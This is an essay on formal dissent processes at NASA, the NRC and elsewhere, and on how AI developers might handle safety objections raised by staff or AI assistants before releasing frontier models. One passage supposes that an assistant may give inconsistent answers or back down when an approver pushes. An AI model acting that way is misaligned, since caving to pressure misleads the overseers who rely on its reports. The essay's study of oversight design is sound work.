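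POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a report by a government watchdog group, describes how NASA then handles the dissent. The two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, followed by each side's position, reasons and recommendations. The responsible manager reads it and decides, or in an urgent case can hear both sides in person instead. A dissenter who loses can appeal up the chain of command as far as the head of NASA, which has happened at least twice.

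The disputed decision usually waits in the meantime. A manager can go ahead anyway, but has to acknowledge the dissent and accept responsibility for the risk. This is probably the most useful feature for an AI developer to copy, because it makes approvers be open about releasing a model over an objection without giving every dissenter a veto. But the process has no fixed deadline, and two cases that a NASA safety manager helped with took between four and seven months.

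The joint document would be a good test of an AI-raised objection, because a dissenter cannot agree on the facts with the other side without having seen the evidence. If an assistant found that evidence in Slack channels or training logs that the dissenter has no permission to open, the dissenter can only repeat the assistant's account. Anyone who presses an objection therefore needs access to every record the assistant used to support it.

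NASA also has an anonymous channel for reporting safety hazards. People mail their reports to a contractor, who removes identifying details before NASA's safety staff investigate. POGO found that by 2020, people had used it at least 808 times in 33 years. NASA doesn't need to know who sent a report because investigators can inspect the hazard themselves. A dissent about whether a risk is acceptable is different because the two sides may agree on every fact, and the manager needs to hear from someone who weighs those facts differently.

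### How often dissent works, and what it costs

There are few good figures on the outcomes of dissents. NASA has no central record of its dissents, so nobody can calculate how many changed a decision. At the NRC, the closest thing to a count comes from a panel that reviewed all 47 formal dissents filed from 1994 until about 2001. NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002) reports that the panel recommended awards for two filers whose dissents had changed and improved regulatory decisions, recommended letters of commendation for five more, and found that another six had already received enough recognition.

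Two of the 47 filings is about 4%, but the real figure could be higher because the panel was looking for people to reward, not counting changed decisions. The 13 filings (28%) that the panel thought deserved recognition are a better guide to how many were useful, since a dissent can be useful without stopping anything.

Surveys differ on what happened to the people who filed. NRC (2014) surveyed the 12 people who had filed a Differing Professional Opinion since 2004 and still worked at the agency. All nine who replied said that management had heard their views, seven said that the process had added value to the decision, and six had received an award. But the survey excluded former employees, including any who may have left because of how the agency treated them.

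People who used the non-concurrence process gave a much worse account. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes an internal survey in which 75% of participants reported poor performance reviews after they objected, and 63% felt excluded from work activities. Only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. These figures are self-reported, but the agency's inspector general substantiated several of the claims about performance reviews.

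So few people file that survey results about them can be almost meaningless. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) reports that 100% of those who answered a 2016 survey of filers had experienced negative consequences, but concedes that only one person may have answered. Lochbaum, a critic of the agency at the Union of Concerned Scientists, has stronger evidence from surveys of the whole staff. In 2015, only 68% said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation.

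Fear can silence people even if retaliation is rare. In the NRC's 2014 figures, 18% of staff worried that filing could affect their career development, and another 46% were unsure. According to Harrison's report, a bad experience can deter both the filer and colleagues who hear about it. The report also found that filers worried mostly about whether the processes worked, while the managers who decided cases worried mostly about how long they took. Many of the people interviewed thought the NRC should keep both processes even if neither ever changed a decision, because staff should have a formal way to be heard. That would be a poor reason to set up a dissent team, which exists to change decisions when the evidence requires it.

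### Dissent with every right and no effect

Few dissenters have more standing than Troy Pruett did as a director with nearly 25 years at the NRC who oversaw the inspectors at every nuclear plant in one of its regions. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes the formal dissents he filed after one of a reactor's two emergency generators exploded during a test at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. The license allowed the reactor to run for 10 days without that generator. The NRC extended this to 21 days and then to 62, and Pruett dissented both times.

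The review panel made 18 observations, many of which supported Pruett. Under NRC guidance, staff were not supposed to consider requests for more than 14 days. In calculating the risk, the owner assumed that no other safety equipment would fail or be out of service, and staff had not independently checked the calculation behind the first extension. In 2015 the agency had refused a similar request from another plant, and the panel could find no difference between the two. Most of the panel still concluded that the NRC had been right to approve the extensions.

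Lochbaum finds this inexplicable, but breaking a procedure does not always make a reactor unsafe, and the majority may have thought the risk was acceptable. Management had also chosen three of the four panel members. An AI assistant could have found several of the 18 problems by comparing the approvals with the agency's guidance and earlier decisions. But more findings of that kind would probably not have helped Pruett, because the panel accepted the findings and disagreed about what followed from them.

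After Egypt and Syria's surprise attack on Israel in October 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small review unit to argue against whatever the prevailing assessment was. According to Israeli press reports, the unit warned before October 7, 2023, that the common view that Hamas was deterred might be wrong. The warnings did not change that view before Hamas attacked.

The unit had official permission to disagree, but nobody had to act on what it wrote. Its job may even have made it easier to ignore, as can happen to any devil's advocate. The failure also looks simpler in hindsight than it was. A unit that always argues the contrary case will often be wrong, so its readers may have seen many false warnings before the correct one. A dissent team that forwards everything its AI assistant suggests would have the same problem.

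### What staff at AI companies can do

At Anthropic, the two executives who decide on a risk report must receive internal criticism of it, but they don't have to respond. Some people have chosen to leave instead, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk.

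By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). Resigning gives a dissenter a public audience but ends their access to the evidence. It also turns a specific objection into a general complaint, which the company can answer with assurances rather than facts.

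On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees still at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back. Six days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Staff pressure may have contributed, but the timing alone does not prove it.

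California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some of these employees. Frontier developers may not retaliate against staff who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents and who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, though an update might arrive after the model has been released.

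The law protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. Someone who merely forwards a list of AI-raised objections may not hold that belief, and so may have weaker protection than someone who has read the evidence and found it convincing. The law covers only dangers and violations, so an employee who argues that a test was too small to support a claim would also need company policy to protect them.

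Other safeguards are voluntary. Under the accord that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, six of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so companies may choose their teams and auditors before they know what the standards require. Having a safety team will matter less than whether it can demand a written answer and go to the auditor without management's permission.

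In a commentary discussing Anthropic's August risk report, thezvi suggests that Anthropic's staff know in advance what they will measure, and may therefore improve a model's results on those measures without making it safer. The Claude-written review inside the report raised the same concern. Claude could only state it in writing, whereas thezvi can also debate it, though an outsider has no right to an answer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to request an outside review of the report but had not done so by mid-August, and thezvi thought the trustees should at minimum request one next time.

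thezvi also complains that the report several times concedes a version of an objection and then leaves its conclusion unchanged. A right to a written answer should therefore require the approver to explain what the objection means for the decision, not just whether it is correct. The US Department of Energy goes further. In its dissent process, POGO reports, a manager who wants to depart from the review panel's recommendation needs a senior official's approval. At an AI company where the chief executive is the approver, that role would have to go to the board.

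### Blaming the machine

Given what happened to some dissenters at the NRC, employees may want to attribute objections to the AI assistant. Wang and Kuang argue that if a system routinely raises disagreements as part of the work, no team member has to face the social penalty for dissent. They didn't test this, but it is plausible for objections that really did begin with an assistant. An employee can then put an awkward mismatch between two numbers on the agenda without accusing a colleague of anything.

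However, an approver risks little by ignoring an objection that nobody took a risk to raise. In the group experiment in which an AI presented junior members' views as its own, one senior member ignored the messages because they came from an AI. Colleagues may also suspect that someone is using the AI to hide their own objection. Wang and Kuang themselves warn that AI output can cause tension when it challenges people's expertise, and can let whoever controls the AI dominate the discussion. A dissenter who writes the prompt and chooses which results to show is still responsible for the objection, and the approver may point that out.

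Experts seem to judge advice partly by who they think gave it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave doctors chest X-rays with diagnostic advice that was all written by human experts but sometimes attributed to an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, while doctors with less experience of reading X-rays did not. Wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate whether it was attributed to a human or an AI, so the radiologists' low opinion of AI advice did not protect them from its errors. The experts who approve frontier models might also mark down an objection because an AI raised it. But the doctors were receiving help with a diagnosis, not criticism of a decision they wanted to make, and attitudes to AI may have changed since the study.

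The other problem arises when the approver asks questions, such as how serious the objection is compared with problems in the last release, or what evidence would settle it. An assistant can answer at once and may cite the right files. But it might give a different answer in another session, and it may back down if the approver pushes hard enough. A person can also back down, but has to explain the change of mind to colleagues and can lose their trust if there was no good reason for it.

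### Who should put their name to an objection?

NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older set of training slides, listed three conditions for a formal dissent. The disagreement needed a sound rationale, and an individual had to judge it important enough for higher management to review and specifically request that review. Saying "The other alternative is better" was not enough. An AI assistant can supply the rationale, but a person must meet the other two conditions.

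A dissent team could use the same test. One named person would adopt each objection that depends on judgment before it goes to the approver. To adopt an objection, that person would have to read the records behind it, believe that the approver should answer it before going ahead, and be willing to withdraw it if the answer is good. They would not need to have thought of it first or to oppose the release as a whole. In the invented case of the 500 coding jobs, the dissenter can say, "The assistant flagged 40 logs, I read them all, and 11 show the problem." That is more persuasive than the assistant's list, and the approver can question the person who chose the 11 logs.

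The main argument against this rule is that people will adopt the objections that are safe to press and leave the risky ones. If nobody adopts an objection, the team should find out whether nobody believes it or nobody dares to press it. Members could give their reasons privately to someone outside their chain of command.

If nobody believes an objection that depends on judgment, the team should not press it. It can stay in the log in case new evidence turns up. If someone believes it but is afraid to press it, a surrogate can present it, as at the NRC, and take the approver's questions back to the dissenter. A surrogate from outside the company would have less to lose. Using a surrogate is slower than speaking directly, and it may not hide who the dissenter is in a small team where everyone knows who worked on which test.

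Some objections do not need a person to press them. If an assistant finds that a figure in a system card differs from the one in the test results, the approver can send someone to compare them, just as NASA's investigators can inspect a hazard without knowing who reported it. The team should pass on such findings with the exact records attached, and the developer should have to correct or explain each one. If the case for release depended on the wrong figure, the objection becomes a matter of judgment, and a person should then take it up.

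The team should also record which objections began with an AI assistant. Hiding this would damage the dissenter's credibility if it came out, and the approver may have good reason to ask, because an assistant related to the model under review could share its blind spots. But the approver does not need to know at the start. A developer could follow the NRC's rule about motives and have reviewers assess the evidence before telling them where the objection came from. If the reviewers then find the objection less convincing, they should have to explain what is wrong with the evidence.
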